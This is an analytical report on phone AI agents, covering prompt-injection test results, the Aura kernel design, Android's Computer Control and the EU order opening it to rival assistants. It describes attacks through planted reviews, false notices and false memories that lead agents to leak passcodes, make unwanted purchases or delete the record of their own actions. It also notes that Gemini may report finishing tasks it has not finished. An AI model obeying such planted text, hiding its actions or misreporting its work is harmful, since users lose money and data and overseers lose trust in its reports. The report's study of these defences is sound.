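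These figures cannot be ranked, because the companies use different tests and VentureBeat found that they disclose different things. The phone experiments used older models than Opus 5, so a phone agent based on Opus 5 would probably resist many of the attacks used in them. But Opus 5's perfect browser score came from a fixed number of scenarios that Anthropic chose, and Jin and colleagues showed that an agent can do much worse when an attacker prepares specifically for it.

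### Limits outside the model

All these tests measure model resistance, which is how reliably a model ignores instructions that did not come from its user. Training can improve resistance, but some chance of failure remains. Under a system-enforced limit, the operating system blocks a forbidden action regardless of the model's output, as Android's sandbox stops an app from opening another app's files. If the system lets a grocery agent use only the supermarket's app, the agent cannot read a banking app even if a planted review has fooled it.

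Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this sort because the same attacks worked on so many models. Zou and colleagues propose a detailed design, which they call Aura. It grew out of their analysis of the Doubao assistant, which they organised under four headings:

- Identity: the assistant and the apps it operated could not reliably verify each other.
- Perception: it treated what it saw on the screen as true, including the false network notice in Gmail.
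- Reasoning: besides planting instructions, an attacker could plant a false memory, such as the wrong name for the user's bank, and influence later tasks.
- Action: it kept the same sweeping permissions for every task, and a compromised agent could delete the record of what it had done.

Aura divides the assistant's work between several agents so that no single one can both interpret the user's request and operate every app. A system agent plans the task but cannot operate other companies' apps. Each of those apps has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and carries out requests using that app's functions. A protected part of the operating system, called the agent kernel, checks and passes on every message between the agents.

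The kernel recognises each agent by its digital identity, which the researchers' proposed registry would issue after checking the developer. The identity sets the agent's maximum permissions and lists the internet addresses it may contact. The supermarket's agent could be allowed to place orders but not to read contacts, and the kernel would block it from sending data to any address not on its list.

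The kernel also labels information by origin. Anything from a website or another company's app counts as untrusted, and the label stays attached when an agent copies the information or draws a conclusion from it. If an agent tries to use untrusted information in a sensitive action, such as a payment, the kernel pauses the action and asks the user to approve it. An agent therefore could not send a gift card to a stranger's email address it found in a review without the user seeing a request for approval.

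Some of Aura's checks, such as whether an internet address is on the list, do not depend on a model's judgement. But the kernel also uses a language model to check whether a proposed action fits the user's request. That model can make mistakes, and in the tests it blocked a harmless action. An attacker might also be able to deceive it, so this check makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they fail.

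### How much Aura's results prove

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of the Doubao assistant on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench.

| Measure | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed low-risk tasks | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Carried out the harmful action in high-risk tasks | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
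| Average time per task | About 441 seconds | About 513 seconds | About 69 seconds |

The researchers call the figure for high-risk tasks an attack success rate, but only ten of the 45 tasks involved planted instructions, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. The figure is therefore not evidence that Aura resists prompt injection better than Doubao does. Doubao's failures came in tasks that required judgement about content. In one, the assistant forwarded a memo's passcode despite an instruction in the memo not to include it. In another, it posted a comment endorsing hate speech.

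Doubao's perfect score on the ten injection tasks is not strong evidence either. An agent that obeyed one in five planted instructions would still have about a 10% chance of passing all ten.

Aura also differed from Doubao in several ways at once. Doubao operated apps through their screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model and called mock functions instead of real apps. Aura's better results could come from the kernel, the model or the simpler environment, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Some of the speed gain is probably real, because Aura did not have to upload and interpret a screenshot at every step. But the mock functions also avoided delays that occur with real apps, such as waiting for a supermarket's server or dealing with an item that has just sold out.

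A prototype also cannot show whether companies would take part. Aura needs the developer of each target app to provide an agent or a set of functions, and Tencent and Alibaba refused to let Doubao operate their apps even though it required no work from them. A prototype cannot show whether the registry would treat small developers fairly, how many approval requests people would tolerate, or whether experienced attackers would find a way around the kernel.

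### Which control stops which failure

The experiments make it possible to compare the main controls by the failures that each could prevent.

| Control | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| App review | Malicious apps that hide text, show false login pages or intercept what an agent types | Instructions in a message, web page or product review |
| User confirmation | A payment or message that the user can see is wrong | Actions the agent does not recognise as sensitive, and leaks that occur before it asks |
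| Isolation | Other apps interfering with the agent, and the agent seeing unrelated notifications | Planted text inside the app that the agent is supposed to use |
| Limits on target apps and actions | A shopping agent opening a bank or messaging app | Harm within an app and through an action that the limits allow |

App review is more useful for the other apps on the phone than for the agent. Rejecting Zhang and colleagues' malicious app would have prevented all seven attacks. Vetting the agent's developer would not have helped, because the developer was honest. Reviewers can still check whether an agent handles text and screenshots safely, which would have caught some of the programming mistakes in the five agents.

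How well confirmation works depends heavily on who decides when to ask. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent usually asks when its model judges an action to be sensitive, and that planted text can make the action look routine. A firmer rule would require the user to approve every payment. The operating system would have to display the recipient and amount, and prevent the agent and other apps from pressing the approve button. This rule would not protect the contract deadline in the competition, because marking an email as read is too ordinary to justify asking the user.

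Limits on which apps an agent can use have a similar gap. The competition's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, and an email assistant needs access to email. In the grocery example, blocking every app except the supermarket's would stop a planted review from making the agent open the user's banking app, but not from making it add a gift card to the basket. A limit on actions could stop that if the user had authorised only a repeat of last week's order. The system would have to set this limit before the agent read any reviews, or the attacker could influence it.

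An independent developer can make an agent ask the user for confirmation and can choose a model that is harder to deceive. But the developer cannot stop another app from drawing over the screen, or guarantee that a deceived agent will stay within its task if the agent uses an accessibility service that reaches every app. Only the operating system can provide those protections, which gives Google a security reason to offer agents more limited access, such as through Computer Control.

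## Android Computer Control: access for preinstalled assistants

Google built an early phone agent using the same access that it now denies to other developers' agents on Google Play. In May 2025 it demonstrated Project Astra, an experimental assistant that found a document online, scrolled through it and searched YouTube for related videos. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), the prototype recorded the screen with Android's screen-capture feature and sent taps and swipes through an accessibility service. It was so slow that Google played parts of the demo video at double speed. It also occupied the phone while it worked, so a call or an alarm could disrupt the task.

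Computer Control, Google's replacement, runs the target app on a hidden display, which leaves the main screen free. It extends software that Google added to Android in 2022, which already lets a Chromebook show and operate a phone's apps. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced the framework in February 2026 and told developers that assistants would be able to operate their apps "with zero code" on their part.

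### How a session works

Google's developer guide outlines what happens when an assistant reorders last week's groceries this way. In *android intelligent os core modules*, the programmer utzcoz (2026) traces the steps in more detail through Android's source code.

1. The assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six apps it wants to use. It must hold a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android gives only to apps with an approved signature.
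2. Android asks the user, who can allow this session, allow all future ones or refuse. The phone must be unlocked when the session begins.
3. Android creates the hidden display, with a virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and the assistant opens the supermarket's app there. The app has its usual data, including the order history.
4. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to press and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the basket is ready.
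5. The assistant hands the app over to the user for the payment. The user can also watch a live copy of the hidden display and take over at any point.

After each action, the assistant can wait for Android to signal that the screen has probably stopped changing. In the code that utzcoz examined in March 2026, a timer sent this signal two seconds after a tap and three seconds after an app opened, so placing an order that took 20 taps would involve about 40 seconds of waiting. Google's programmers had marked the timer as temporary. The code also allowed five sessions at once, whereas Google's guide allows only one, in which the assistant uses its target apps one after another.

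Android can also confine the assistant to the apps it named. Ramin created three settings for this in a change to Android's code, *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*. The loosest lets the assistant open almost any app, the middle one allows the named apps and any app that has no icon in the phone's app menu, and the strictest allows only the named apps. According to utzcoz, the screens where users grant permissions are off limits under all three. An assistant therefore cannot approve its own requests for more access the way SharkBot does.

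### Comparison with an accessibility service

An accessibility service stays on until somebody switches it off, and it can operate a phone that nobody is holding. Cobrowse, which makes remote-support software, uses one to offer "unattended access" to the whole device, according to its manual *full device remote control*. Computer Control is narrower than an accessibility service in most respects.

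| | Accessibility service | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any app whose service the user switches on | A preinstalled assistant with an approved signature |
| Scope | Nearly everything on the screen, in any app | Up to six named apps |
| Duration | Until the user or the service switches it off | One session |
| Visibility | Acts on the main screen, unless malware covers it | Acts on a hidden display, with a notification and an optional live view |
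| Revocation | A switch in settings, which some trojans stop the user from reaching | A button that stops the task, and a permission setting |

The difference in duration depends on what the user chooses. In the March code, "always allow" let an assistant start later sessions without asking again, making that choice more like switching on an accessibility service. Singh (2026) found in November that Google's assistant, Gemini, still needed approval for each new app (*Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*). A session can also continue after the phone locks if the assistant requests this at the start.

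Computer Control does not clearly improve visibility either. Someone watching the phone would see an accessibility service pressing buttons, unless malware had hidden the activity, but has to open the live view to see what the assistant is doing on the hidden display. Android does warn users who try to open an app that the assistant is already using. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports the text of this warning, which offers to stop the task and open the app.

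The hidden window cannot reach the rest of the device, but Google still processes its contents in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. ByteDance's assistant also sends its screenshots to the company's servers. With Computer Control, the screenshots should at least leave out private messages that arrive on the main screen during the task.

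### Malice, deception and error

Computer Control is much less useful to criminals than an accessibility service. A trojan disguised as an antivirus app cannot get the permission, even if the victim follows its instructions, because its signature is not on the approved list. Android also ignores taps on the consent dialog if another app may be covering it, which guards against the trick that Fratantonio and colleagues used on their participants. But Google has kept accessibility services, so trojans can still use them.

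The list of named apps also limits what a deceived assistant can do, although a planted review could still change the grocery order. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that planted text could make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages through an app's chat. If the session includes several apps, an instruction planted in one could affect the assistant's actions in another.

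Gemini is supposed to leave payments to the user. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) describes asking it to order a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato. Gemini got past an unexpected screen about dark mode, found the dish, chose the portion size and stopped before paying. But Google's guide makes the assistant responsible for handing over control and describes no check by Android for payment pages. Planted text that misled Gemini about what a button did might therefore get past this safeguard too.

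Computer Control protects users least against ordinary mistakes. Google warns on its help page that Gemini might press the wrong button, add the wrong quantity or report that it has finished when it hasn't. A user who reviews the basket before paying could still fail to notice that Gemini chose the wrong brand of yoghurt. On the same page, Google holds users responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases.

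Google calls monitoring the most important protection, and a footnote to its July announcement tells users to "supervise closely, interrupt when needed" (Google, 2026). Close supervision undermines the main advantage of a hidden display, which is that the user can do something else. Singh watched Gemini work because it was fascinating, but people are unlikely to watch a routine grocery order so closely.

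Google has started to build better controls for people who aren't watching their agents work. In August 2026, Mehta and AssembleDebug found a new page in the privacy settings of a test version of Android for agents that can read information or act in apps (*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, 2026). Google had also promised a symbol, similar to those for the camera and microphone, that shows when an agent is working in the background. The symbol could remind users of a task they had forgotten, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was following a stranger's instructions.

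### Which assistants and phones have it

Under Google's guide, only assistants that a phone maker has preinstalled can get access. In practice, this has meant Gemini. In early testing, 9to5Google found only the Google app, which runs Gemini, in the permission's settings. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* described the framework as "currently reserved for Google's services" in July 2026, when the Commission ordered Google to open it to rivals.

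Since May, Google has expanded the feature to more phones, countries and target apps. Sood (2026), in *Samsung's newest foldables are first in line for Gemini Intelligence upgrades*, reported its arrival on three folding phones in July, and Singh lists the Pixel 11 among the phones that had it by November.

| 2026 | Phones with Gemini's screen automation | Countries | Target apps |
|---|---|---|---|
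| March | Samsung Galaxy S26, then Google Pixel 10 | US, and South Korea on Samsung phones only | 6 |
| July | Also Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8, Z Fold 8 Ultra and Z Flip 8 | US and South Korea | More than 40 |
| November | Also Google Pixel 11 | Also the UK, India and Japan | 114 |

In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Google's wider package of AI features would also come to the Motorola Signature 27. Later that month, Singh's account of supported phones still mentions only Pixels and some expensive Samsung models.

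Android Authority concluded from the code that either Google or the phone maker could approve an assistant to use Computer Control, so Samsung might be able to approve one of its own. That assistant could still depend on Google, because Google's servers supply the list of apps that Computer Control can operate.

In June, Google limited Gemini's screen automation to adults with personal accounts. Excluding work and school accounts was sensible because utzcoz found no way for a company's administrator to manage Computer Control.

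### Google's list of target apps

Siddiqui found the list of target apps on several phones in November. Google had publicly named only a few of the apps. The list grew from 106 apps to 114 in two days, and phones running an early test version of Android had 20 more. Google now says in its guide that the framework works with "a limited set of target apps".

Each entry pairs the app's name with the signature of the official version. This helps defend against counterfeits like the fake WeChat and Gmail that Zou and colleagues got the Doubao assistant to open, because a criminal can copy an app's name and appearance but not its developer's signature.

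The list also gives Google influence over which businesses get orders. In India, Gemini can use Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit, but not their competitors Swiggy and Zepto. A Swiggy customer who wants Gemini to order dinner has to switch to Zomato or order by hand. A restaurant service that Google leaves out could lose customers while it waits, and it can't learn from the list alone what it would have to do to get in. Google may have good reasons to add apps gradually, since it has to check that Gemini can operate them. Microsoft Word and Outlook, for example, are on the list but don't yet work.

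### Whether a developer can refuse

The May 2026 version of Google's guide describes no setting that would let app developers refuse automation. Under the guide, an assistant may limit which apps it targets, which leaves the choice to the assistant's developer.

Android can exclude an app from automation. In *Update ComputerControl Activity policy*, Ramin made session requests fail if they name an app that is "not allowed to be automated". Google could therefore honour a developer's request to stay off the list, but the guide describes no way to make such a request. McCullough wrote that Google was working with a small group of app developers, so some of the listed companies may have agreed in advance.

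*Add manifest attribute for display across devices* (Chilun, 2021) let Android developers stop parts of their apps from streaming to another device. This might have given them a way to block the assistant too, since Computer Control uses related software, but Google does not say in its guide that Computer Control respects this choice. Developers could also mark every window with FLAG_SECURE to try to block the assistant's screenshots. However, that would prevent customers from taking screenshots of their own orders, and Google does not say in the guide whether the flag works on the hidden display.

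The surest published way for developers to keep Gemini from using screen automation on their apps is to make them available as Connected Apps, which exchange information with Gemini directly. According to Google's help page, Gemini does not use screen automation on these apps. Diaz (2026), in *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*, reported in October that Google had opened a preview of this system to developers. The system would do little for a developer that wanted no involvement with Gemini.

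ByteDance's protocol for the second Doubao phone treats a developer's silence as permission, but it gives developers a clearer right to refuse than Google's approach does. Google's approach has so far reached fewer apps, but Google appears to decide which ones.

### AppFunctions

AppFunctions, Android's system for structured integration, gives the developer much more control. The developer describes each function in a form that an assistant can search. In McCullough's example, someone asks Gemini for pictures of their cat. Gemini finds a suitable function in Samsung's Gallery app, calls it and displays the photos it returns, without opening the app.

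Before passing each call to an app, Android confirms the assistant's identity and its permission to use that app, and checks that neither the developer nor a company's administrator has disabled the function. The app also receives the assistant's name and signature, so a bank's app could respond to Gemini and refuse an unknown program. Screen automation, by contrast, reaches the app as taps, which are hard to attribute. In the code utzcoz examined, Android kept a record of these calls for seven days.

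Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, but that the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

A supermarket could offer a function for repeating an old order but none for buying gift cards, so an assistant tricked into buying one would have no function to call. But somebody has to write each function. If the supermarket hasn't written one for replacing sold-out yoghurt, the assistant has to go back to using the screen or ask the user. The developer could also leave out price comparison for commercial reasons, even if customers wanted it.

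AppFunctions is not open to every assistant either. Its permission is easy to request, but utzcoz found that Android also checks assistants against an approved list, which can change without a full system update. App developers don't control which assistants are approved, though they do decide what their apps offer.

### Preinstallation as the test for access

Developers of rival assistants have reason to complain about the timing. In October 2025, Android Authority found Computer Control in Android's code, and Google announced its ban on autonomous use of accessibility services. Four weeks after the ban took effect in January 2026, Google introduced Computer Control with Gemini as its user. Independent developers on Google Play could not use this better method, and the ban had already stopped their assistants from acting autonomously through accessibility services, the older and cruder one.

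The timing doesn't prove that Google imposed the ban to help Gemini. Google had been trying to restrict accessibility services since 2017, long before Gemini existed, and banking trojans gave it a strong reason. But the ban favours Gemini whatever Google intended, and Google benefits as both the platform owner and an assistant's developer.

Google's best reply is that Computer Control differs greatly from an accessibility service because it confines the assistant to named apps and gives the user a way to stop it. Google also withholds the permission from ordinary downloaded apps, so a fake antivirus app can't ask for it. If users could grant it to any app, criminals would write tutorials on granting this permission too, and a thief could operate apps on a hidden display while the victim used the phone.

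This is a good argument for vetting assistants but a weaker one for requiring them to be preinstalled. The named apps, the consent dialog and the stop button would restrict a downloaded assistant just as they restrict Gemini. Preinstallation does make it easier to hold someone accountable, because a phone maker has a reputation to protect and can remove an assistant through an update. But ByteDance also got the first Doubao assistant preinstalled, through a deal with ZTE, with permissions far broader than Computer Control's.

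Preinstallation is also poor evidence that an assistant can resist planted instructions. A Gemini model was the easiest to deceive in both the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues and the phone tests by Chen and colleagues. Google's newer models may do better. But Google's preinstallation test would still exclude an independent assistant built on a more resistant model, and could admit a less resistant one that a phone maker had preinstalled.

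Android already has most of what it would need to grant this access without requiring preinstallation. The ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission depends on an approved signature, and a downloaded app can carry a signature just as a preinstalled one can. Google could test an independent assistant and add its signature to the list of approved signatures, which would keep trojans out without requiring the developer to make a deal with Samsung.

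## The European Commission's order to open Android to rival assistants

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give assistants that users download the kind of access that Computer Control gives Gemini. Google may assess those assistants first and reject any that fail. The order applies in the EU and also covers ten other Android features, such as wake words. Google has until August 2027 to comply with most of it, and has asked a court to annul the order.

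### Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act

The order is based on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The Commission designated Android under the DMA in September 2023, along with other Google services such as Search and Google Play, and Google has had to comply with it for all of them since March 2024.

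Under Article 6(7), which covers operating systems, a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective use of the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If Gemini can order groceries on a hidden display, a competitor's assistant must be able to do so too, and Google cannot charge the competitor for the access.

The same article makes an exception for measures that stop this access from compromising the integrity of the gatekeeper's operating system, virtual assistant or other features, as long as they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper justifies them. If "integrity" is read narrowly, the exception might not let Google guard against harms such as a trojan sending a victim's savings to a money mule, since the trojan may leave Android itself working perfectly.

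The Commission can use specification proceedings, which must finish within six months, to spell out what a gatekeeper has to do. In these proceedings, the Commission doesn't judge whether the company has broken the law and cannot impose a fine. But the result is binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Gemini's position on Android

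The Commission's main concern is that Google controls both Android and one of the assistants competing on it. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and Google already uses those devices to distribute Gemini. The Commission found that Gemini had almost exclusive access to voice activation, actions in other apps and information about what the user is doing, while Android withheld these features from assistants that users had installed. Without them, a competitor's assistant would be worse than Gemini even if it used a better model.

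Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank in Brussels, adds that most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls which AI services can compete. It also argues that AI services improve with use, which could make an early lead hard to reverse. Bruegel points out that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, whereas the DMA lets the Commission act before one company dominates the market.

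Critics at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubt that phones matter so much. Their comments to the Commission cite October 2025 figures that put Gemini at about 813 million monthly sessions on desktop computers and 369 million on mobile devices (ICLE, 2026). They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT had roughly 70 percent of chatbot use in the EU in April 2026. On this view, Google is the challenger, and the order takes away one of its few advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic.

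The figures show that competitors can reach Europeans without special access to Android. But the figures mostly measure people asking a chatbot questions or getting help with writing, which works well in a browser. An assistant that orders groceries through a phone's apps needs access to the phone, even if its developer's website is popular. ICLE's evidence is therefore a better argument against opening all 11 features than against opening screen automation.

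The Commission opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026 and sent Google its preliminary findings on 27 April. It published draft measures at the same time and gave other companies and the public until 13 May to comment, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). It adopted the final decision on 16 July, 11 days before its deadline.

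### The 11 features

The Commission groups the features by what an assistant needs.

| Need | Feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to start the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| | Wake word that works at any time | No |
| Information about what the user is doing | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
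| | Context-aware suggestions, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Ability to act | Structured integration | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Yes |
| | Control of system settings, such as Bluetooth | Yes |
| Computing resources | Google's AI models on the phone | No |
| | The developer's own AI models on the phone | No |
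| | Running in the background | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, counts 12 features, compared with 13 in the April draft. The difference seems to come from grouping. The draft listed access to Google's own services separately, while the decision includes access to apps such as Gmail, Calendar and Maps under structured integration.

Some conditions apply to every feature. Google must offer access on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers, and that access must work as well as Google's own. Google cannot add needless steps for the user or require an assistant to be the phone's default first. It must also give developers documentation and technical help, and let them test the features before release. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time as Gemini.

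### The rules for screen automation

The Commission's example is an assistant that, with the user's consent, reads a shopping list and orders each item from a supermarket's app in the background. The Commission names Computer Control as Android's way of doing this, but leaves the technical design to Google, which could open Computer Control to competitors or build an equivalent. Either way, competitors' access must be as effective as Gemini's, and small details could affect that. If Google removed Computer Control's built-in wait after each tap for Gemini but kept it for competitors, their assistants would take noticeably longer to buy groceries, and Google would be violating the order. By the same reasoning, if Gemini's users can approve a session with one tap, Google shouldn't be able to send a competitor's users through several pages of settings.

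Google will also find it hard to keep requiring that assistants be preinstalled. The order concerns assistants that users choose to install, and Google may not set commercial requirements beyond the permitted eligibility conditions. A developer should therefore not need a deal with Samsung for its assistant to operate apps on a Samsung phone.

Phone makers can still choose which apps to preinstall, set defaults and charge companies for those positions, as long as their changes to Android don't obstruct the access. Google must provide the access itself and cannot pass that work on to phone makers. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, a commentary on the April draft, predicts problems with this arrangement. When the DMA required Android to offer users a choice of browsers and search engines, Google argued that it did not control how phone makers introduced the choice, and full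 implementation took about a year longer than it should have. Screen automation depends more on each maker's version of Android than a choice screen does, so similar delays seem quite possible.

Accessibility services are not among the 11 features. Google Play can apparently keep its ban on using them for autonomous actions, but independent developers would have a better method.

### Changes between April and July

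The April draft allowed third-party assistants to find the apps installed on a phone and "take control of other apps" by "imitating user interactions", as quoted in Apple's (2026) submission against the draft. Google could restrict this only through integrity measures backed by "objective and verifiable evidence" of a risk and its size, and any restriction had to apply to Google's own services too. The July decision is more cautious about the five features that the Commission considers most sensitive.

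| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the five sensitive features | Open to third-party apps with the user's consent, subject to justified integrity measures | Google may limit access to assistants that meet eligibility conditions |
| Limits on an app's purpose | Not allowed | An assistant may have to show that it can reason and act autonomously |
| Vetting | By an independent third party, with the same rules for Google | By Google and independent certifiers |
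| Deadline | 1 January 2027 for most features, mid-2027 for a few | 1 August 2027 for nearly everything |
| Technical method | Often required Google to open particular programming interfaces | More often requires a result |
| Progress reports | Google had to supply versions of all of them for publication | Google must supply a public version of the final report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks |

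Security specialists had criticized the draft. In *Consultation on the proposed measures for Alphabet to ensure interoperability with Android*, Rogers (2026) told the Commission that its two main documents mentioned security only once, in connection with updates. Rogers runs a security company and formerly chaired the mobile industry's Fraud and Security Group. He found "little to no threat analysis" in the measures and warned that makers of commercial spyware would set up front companies, falsify documents and bribe individuals to get this access.

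The Commission says comments from Google and others informed the final measures. Certification addresses part of Rogers's criticism, since a trojan's developer can no longer get screen automation just by persuading a victim to consent. It also creates a new problem, because somebody has to decide who gets certified.

The other changes make Google's compliance harder to check from outside. If the Commission had required a particular programming interface, a fixed set of commands that any developer can call and test, a competitor could quickly show that it was missing or broken. As Wolters Kluwer points out, a requirement to achieve a result forces the Commission to measure whether rivals get what Gemini gets. Fewer published reports will also make it harder for competitors to spot problems early and complain.

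The looser wording does have some advantages, though. Computer Control was still changing from month to month during 2026, so an order tied to one interface could soon have been out of date. Google might also have opened the named interface but let it work badly. The Commission can catch that with a test based on results, provided it has the staff and expertise to run one. It plans to monitor Google particularly closely for two years, with regular reports from the company.

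### How certification will work

Under the July decision, an assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Google writes the detailed conditions, which can cover three areas, according to Wolters Kluwer:

- The assistant's abilities: it must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously.
- The risks of the agent and its model: it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would presumably include prompt injection.
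- The developer's reliability: the developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack.

Google and independent certifiers will both assess assistants. But Google, which wrote the conditions and sells a competing assistant, approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals from developers whose assistants fail. Software that isn't an AI assistant can apply through a separate process.

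Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant, but only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause users immediate harm. Some power of this kind is necessary, because an assistant that started emptying bank accounts would have to be stopped before a committee could meet. However, the standard is loose. Wolters Kluwer asks whether the evidence must be conclusive or need only be consistent with Google's own account, and notes that Google's existing tools for disabling apps, such as Play Protect, have a record of false alarms. A small developer whose assistant was mistakenly suspended for a week could lose many of its users, who would still have Gemini on their phones.

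The main dates are:

- 1 February 2027: Google must publish draft terms, so that other companies and the Commission can comment.
- 1 May 2027: Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks.
- 1 August 2027: the features must be available at the latest. Google is to include them in Android 18, its next major release.
- 1 August 2028: Android 19 must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

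A developer that applies on the first day should know the result by the end of May, about two months before the latest date for access. One that applies after early July might miss the start of access.

Four weeks is a short wait for a company launching a product, but it leaves little time for a serious security test. A certifier could run a set of older attacks in an afternoon, but the MobileProbe experiments showed that a good result on them can be misleading. Refining attacks against a particular agent takes longer, although certifiers could automate much of the work, as the MobileProbe researchers did.

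The published timetable also doesn't cover what happens when a developer changes the model inside a certified assistant. AI companies release new models every few months or even weeks. If each one needed another four-week assessment, certified assistants would always run slightly old models, possibly with weaknesses that newer ones had fixed. Without any reassessment, a certificate could soon describe a product that no longer existed. A sensible rule would let developers update at once, require certifiers to repeat the attack tests afterwards, and allow suspension if the results were much worse. Google would need to treat Gemini's updates the same way, or it could improve its own assistant while its competitors waited.

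### The conflict with the Apple decision

In March 2025, the Commission told Apple how to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. That decision also applied Article 6(7), but it gave the gatekeeper much less discretion. The Commission wrote that the choice of who benefits "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It said Apple could not exclude companies merely because it did not trust them, since trust was a subjective judgement that nobody else could verify. Any integrity measure had to be transparent, open to independent checks and equally binding on Apple's own products, and Apple had to notify the Commission at least four weeks before introducing it.

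Wolters Kluwer describes the July 2026 decision as in "blatant contradiction" with this reasoning. Nobody can verify that something is "adequately hardened" the way they can verify that a headphone pairs within two seconds. The conditions on a developer's procedures come close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer. The decision also contradicts the Commission's reading of the law in the Apple case, where it argued that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, leaving only integrity. Google may now set conditions for privacy, security and integrity.

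The reply is that an agent poses risks that headphones do not. The Apple decision covered functions such as Bluetooth pairing, Wi-Fi setup and notification forwarding, which ICLE calls comparatively bounded, and the Commission could set figures for speed and delay in some of them. An agent with screen automation can press any button in a shopping or messaging app, and prompt injection can make even an honest developer's agent act against its user's interests. Someone has to examine how the agent behaves, and a list of technical permissions cannot replace that examination.

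This justifies an assessment, but it doesn't explain why Google should have so much control over it. Google has a reason to set vague conditions and apply them strictly to its closest competitors. It could keep a rival out without rejecting it outright, by asking for more documents or finding its resistance to attack not quite adequate each time the rival applied.

Measurable conditions would leave less room for this. A certifier could report how often skilled attackers, given a fixed number of attempts, got an assistant to obey planted instructions, and whether the assistant ever paid without the user's approval. Researchers already measure most of this, including in the public competition that Gray Swan organised.

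Applying the same test to Gemini would help even more. If Google set the threshold too high, Gemini would fail too, and if Google set it too low, weak competitors would pass along with strong ones. The April draft required vetting to apply to Google's services on equal terms. The July decision requires the conditions to be non-discriminatory, but the Commission's explanation of it mentions no certificate for Gemini. This gap is serious because a Gemini model had the worst result in that competition.

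The condition on "advanced reasoning capabilities" is the hardest to defend because it has little to do with safety. An assistant that only repeats old grocery orders may well be less dangerous than one that can plan anything. Google could perhaps admit simpler assistants through the separate process for other software. If it didn't, the condition would favour large companies with the most capable models. ICLE already expects OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta to be among the main beneficiaries of the order.

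EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing written before the decision, suggests the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, as another basis for certification. All apps would get ordinary access, but only certified apps would get deep access to the system. Google would no longer set the rules, and developers would have one standard for the whole EU. But the Act's requirements, such as reducing the number of ways into a product and collecting no more data than necessary, are general. Meeting them would not show whether an assistant obeys instructions planted in a product review, so certifiers would need to add tests for agents.

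Even a good certificate would not stop everyone Rogers worries about. A spyware company could qualify with a harmless assistant and change it later, or buy a small developer that had already qualified. Paperwork requirements would be the easiest to get past, because these companies already forge documents. The limits built into Computer Control are more useful, because they would still restrict a spyware company's assistant after it had qualified. Google can keep those limits as long as they also apply to Gemini.

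### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that assistants already had safe access to Android because phone makers helped to vet them. It said the ruling would give outside apps powerful permissions without those safeguards. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, rejected the company's warnings the next day, saying that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*).

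Both statements go too far. Google can test every assistant that wants screen automation and suspend one that turns dangerous, so it is wrong to suggest that outside apps will get this permission without vetting. Phone makers do lose their say over which downloaded assistants may have it, but their own vetting has a mixed record, as ZTE's approval of the first Doubao assistant showed. As for Ribera's reassurance, every model in the public competition failed at least sometimes, so nobody can promise that a certified assistant will never leak private information.

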